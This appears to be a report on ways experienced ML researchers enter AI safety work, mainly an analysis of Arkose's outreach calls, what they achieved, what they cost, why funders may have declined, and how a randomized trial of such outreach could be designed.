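The residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year plus benefits, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a list of ways into the field. Residents also get up to $25,000 for relocation and must spend at least a third of their time at a MATS office in Berkeley, London or Washington. An engineer who earns $300,000 and spends $12,000 a month could live on the top salary but probably not the bottom one. Even the bottom salary is far higher than the ordinary MATS fellowship's stipend, so the residency is more realistic for someone with a mortgage and children.

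The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet. MATS also lets its own alumni use the Bridge track if they temporarily can't join a frontier lab, which leaves fewer places for professors who have never worked on safety.

Anthropic appears to be starting something similar. In early November 2026, Larkin added an Anthropic Residency to the list, describing it as a paid research placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, with applications due by 22 November. This description is second-hand, so the terms are worth confirming with Anthropic. By contrast, Anthropic describes its existing fellowship as open to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience".

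If the terms are as Larkin describes, six weeks is short enough that some people could take leave instead of resigning. Anthropic would see them at work for longer than any interview or ordinary work trial allows, and they would find out whether they liked safety research before giving up a job. Some would go back to their old employers, but Anthropic would have the first chance to hire the rest.

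Engineers without research experience have fewer choices. ARENA, a training programme in London for engineers moving into alignment, lasts four to five weeks and covers travel, accommodation and meals. Its curriculum is also free online, so engineers can work through it in the evenings. Neither option pays a salary, but engineers can try the work without leaving their jobs if they study online or if their employers give them a month off to attend in London.

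## Arkose and direct outreach to mid-career researchers

Arkose, the nonprofit that Gates founded after interviewing conference authors in 2022, emailed researchers who hadn't asked to hear about AI safety and offered them a one-to-one call. Safety courses and workshops, by contrast, usually draw people who have applied. Arkose held calls with 311 machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of funding.

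### From an email to a call

Each week, Arkose emailed 200 to 500 people from a database, and 2.3% responded overall. The emails were nearly identical, with small changes based on details such as whether the recipient worked at a university or a company. Of the 311 calls, 179 came from emails to people with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Most of the others came through referrals or the website, and those callers generally knew more about the subject.

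Arkose judged that 46% of the people it reached by email knew nothing about AI safety before the call, and that another 25% had heard only vague arguments. It therefore introduced the field to roughly 125 researchers, which few other programmes try to do.

The calls lasted 37 minutes on average. The caller explained the catastrophic risks, described safety research close to the person's specialism, and suggested suitable jobs, grants or training. Arkose found that career coaching often didn't suit academics, and that it was more useful to tell them that safety was a serious field, with papers at top conferences and money for research, and to point professors to open grants.

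A single call could therefore help with the first three of the six steps and with worries about standing, but not with pay. A professor who got a grant might also stay at her university.

Afterwards, Arkose could introduce people to one of 41 expert advisers. It also offered to check on their progress, and 114 people set goals for these check-ins. Only 4% had more than one call. The introductions seem to have worked fairly well. Of the 14 people who had given Arkose feedback, nine had already spoken to their expert, and all nine called the connection valuable or extremely valuable.

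In *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*, Vael Gates invited doctoral students as well as professors and industry engineers. Some of the 311 callers therefore don't count as experienced practitioners in this report.

### How many people the calls helped

Arkose's main result was that 78% of people who gave feedback on their first call said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% of the 311 callers, or about 162 people, gave feedback. About 126 of them reported an acceleration, which is 41% of all callers. If the call had also helped everyone who didn't answer, the share would be 89%. The true figure is probably closer to 41%, because people who get little from a call are less likely to fill in a feedback form.

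Most of the reported accelerations were short. By mid-2024, Arkose had feedback from 86 people:

| Reported effect of the call | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months sooner | 53 | 61.6% |
| 3 to 12 months sooner | 12 | 13.9% |
| Significant change of direction | 3 | 3.5% |
| No acceleration reported | 18 | About 21% |

When Arkose later had feedback from 115 people, the number reporting a significant change of direction was still three.

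A researcher who says that a call brought her involvement forward by two months implies that she would have got involved anyway. That makes sense if MATS had referred her, but it is a strange answer from somebody who had never heard of AI safety an hour earlier. Some callers may have wanted to say something kind. Arkose also asked how much people thought the call *would* change their involvement, so the answers are predictions, and people often don't do what they intend.

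Self-reports like these can show whether people liked a call and which parts they found useful. They can also reveal a clear failure. If most people had called the conversation a waste of time, Arkose would have had to rethink its method. The reports also provide some evidence that the calls didn't depend on the founder's skill. Victoria Brook, who trained in medicine and neuroscience, took over as director in 2024, and 76% of the people who gave feedback on her calls reported an acceleration, compared with 79% for Gates.

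Without a comparison group, though, nobody can tell how many participants would have taken the same steps without a call. About 98% of recipients don't respond to a stranger's invitation to talk about AI safety, so those who accept are already unusual and might have joined a course or applied for a job that year anyway.

Arkose also sent people a form six months after their call, which is more useful because it asked what they had done. Of the first 12 to reply, five had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. That is a high rate, but people with something to report are more likely to reply. If nobody else had applied, those five would be about 2% of the 223 people Arkose had spoken with by then, some of them too recently to have received the form. It is also unclear whether the jobs were at safety organizations or whether any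 of the five got one.

### How many emails it took

Arkose's figures give different estimates of how many emails it sent per call. If every response led to a call, a 2.3% response rate means 43 emails per call, or about 7,800 emails for the 179 calls. But sending 200 to 500 emails a week for 78 weeks would total 15,600 to 39,000, two to five times as many. The estimates may differ because Arkose skipped some weeks, counted reminders as separate emails, or counted polite refusals as responses.

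The table extends each estimate to the reported effects. It assumes that people who came through email gave the same answers as other callers and that nobody who skipped the feedback form benefited. The last row applies the 3.5% from the earlier sample to the 52% who gave feedback.

| | Every response became a call | 200 emails a week | 500 emails a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 7,800 | 15,600 | 39,000 |
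| Emails per call | 43 | 87 | 218 |
| Emails per reported acceleration | 110 | 210 | 540 |
| Emails per reported change of direction | 2,400 | 4,800 | 12,000 |

Emails cost almost nothing, but the number of people to contact is limited. If there are 30,000 experienced researchers, 500 emails a week would reach nearly all of them in just over a year. At a 2.3% response rate, contacting each of them once would produce at most 690 calls and about 13 reported changes of direction. If all 13 people went on to apply, that would still be a large gain for organizations the size of METR.

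Arkose was already worried about running out of people to contact. Its response rate fell from 2.9% under Gates to 1.7% under Brook. Arkose had ranked its contacts in late 2023, so by Brook's time it was writing to people it thought less likely to be interested. Brook also worked on British time, which limited calls with American researchers to their mornings.

### Why funders may have refused

Arkose depended on one funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave it $683,000 to start (*SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2023) and later another $10,000. In its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder interested in this kind of work, and several said it was close to meeting their standard. It needed $200,000 to continue for another year and expected to hold 300 to 800 more calls in that time.

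Funders gave Arkose very little feedback on their refusals, and often none. When a reader asked about the reasons, Arkose guessed that funders might worry that poor outreach could make senior people less interested in AI safety.

The feedback forms wouldn't have detected much of this harm, because they went only to people who took a call. If Arkose emailed 20,000 people and one in a hundred came away with a lower opinion of the field, that would be 200 people, more than the 126 who reported an acceleration. Most researchers probably deleted the email and forgot it. Still, Arkose avoided growing quickly because it didn't want experienced people to see AI safety as junior or inexpert. It also acknowledged that a few people had found their calls actively unhelpful.

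Funders may also have doubted that the calls were worth the money. Arkose put the cost at around $1,000 per call. If the 53 people in the lowest category each started six weeks sooner, and the 12 in the next category seven and a half months sooner, the 161 calls held by then produced about 14 years of earlier involvement, at roughly $11,000 per year. That would be extremely cheap if involvement meant full-time research. If only one in ten of these people went on to work full-time, each year of full-time research would cost about $114,000. If only one in 50 did, it would cost about $570,000, which is more than METR's top salary for technical staff.

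The calculation leaves out the three people who changed direction, who could easily matter more than all the others. But its figure of $1,000 per call may be too low. Arkose's total funding divided by 311 calls is about $2,200, which includes the cost of setting up and running the website. Reasonable funders could reach opposite decisions depending on how many callers they expected to pursue careers in AI safety.

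Lack of money is a less likely reason. Coefficient Giving's team for this kind of work gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, and Arkose asked for about 0.13% of that.

The team's own evidence may have favoured work with students. In 2023, it surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 25% named a university group among the four main influences on their careers. These answers were also self-reported, and the team acknowledges they may be skewed. A survey of people already in or near the field is also a poor way to judge outreach to people who haven't yet considered joining it. Arkose hadn't started its calls, so it couldn't have appeared in the results.

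### Who does this work now

No organization appears to have taken over Arkose's combination of unsolicited emails and technical calls. Arkose planned to keep its lists of papers and opportunities online but update them less often. Gates had already moved to FAR.AI. FAR.AI reaches some of the same academics through events such as the September 2026 *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* for faculty, postdoctoral researchers and students.

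For professors and senior industry researchers, the MATS Residency is the closest substitute for a call with Arkose, and it offers far more. But applicants have to submit a work sample and two references and explain why a particular track suits them, which somebody who has never heard of AI safety won't do.

Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme in Berkeley in September 2026, was for experienced professionals, mostly in fields such as operations, law, communications and cybersecurity. It expected applicants to know AI safety already and to explain their concerns about AI. More than 700 people applied. Jacob, one of the organizers, writes in *Lateral Workshop applications* that most of the applications that fell short came from people who hadn't absorbed the priorities of AI safety. Nearly half of the researchers Arkose reached by email would not have met this standard before their call.

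Jacob also lists five services that offer free career advice, including Successif, High Impact Professionals and 80,000 Hours. People generally have to find these services themselves. 80,000 Hours does search for candidates on employers' behalf, and in 2026 it wanted to expand its candidate database. According to one of its job adverts, roughly half the people who got the jobs it was helping to fill had never been in the database.

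### A trial of outreach

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity in another field, has already tested careers calls in a randomized trial. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes the trial, in which 134 people applied for a call of about an hour on how to help animals through their work. The charity invited 68 of them at random and turned the rest away. It surveyed both groups six months after they applied and later checked their jobs on LinkedIn.

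Animal Advocacy Careers interpreted the results as tentative evidence that the calls helped. However, people who had been turned away were less likely to answer the second survey, so the two sets of answers weren't comparable. A separate analysis by the research group Rethink Priorities found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The LinkedIn check avoided missing answers, though it probably came too soon to catch most career changes.

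For AI safety, there are too few conference authors to test outreach in the obvious way, by emailing a random half of a list and comparing job applications from the two halves. Suppose 1% of authors apply to a safety organization each year without any outreach, 2.3% of those emailed take a call, and one in ten of those who take a call apply because of it. The application rate in the emailed half would rise only from 1% to 1.23%. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 33,000 authors in each half, or 66,000 in total, which is more than twice the whole pool of 30,000.

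Randomizing people after they ask for a call would be better. Half would get one within two weeks, and the other half would get a reading list and a call a year later. The invitation would have to mention this lottery, because a professor who books a call and only then learns she must wait a year might be annoyed enough to lose interest.

The main outcome would be whether each person applied to a safety organization during that year. With participants' permission, the organizers could check their names with about 20 employers instead of relying on a survey. They would count applications to frontier labs separately. After two years, someone who didn't know which group each person was in could also check LinkedIn, though by then everyone would have been offered a call.

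If 5% of the waiting group applied and calls raised this to 15%, the trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Arkose held 311 calls in about 18 months, so a similar team could recruit all 280 people in around 16 months. If calls raised the rate to 10% instead, the trial would need about 430 people in each group, and recruiting them would take about four years.

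Randomizing which authors receive emails could still help measure harm. A university unconnected to the outreach could ask authors who were emailed and authors who weren't what they think of AI safety as a field. Many wouldn't answer, but a clearly lower opinion among those emailed would be a warning to anyone planning to email thousands more.

At Arkose's estimate of $1,000 per call, the smaller version of the trial would cost about $280,000 once everyone had received their call, plus the cost of follow-up. Arkose's budget for an ordinary year was $300,000.
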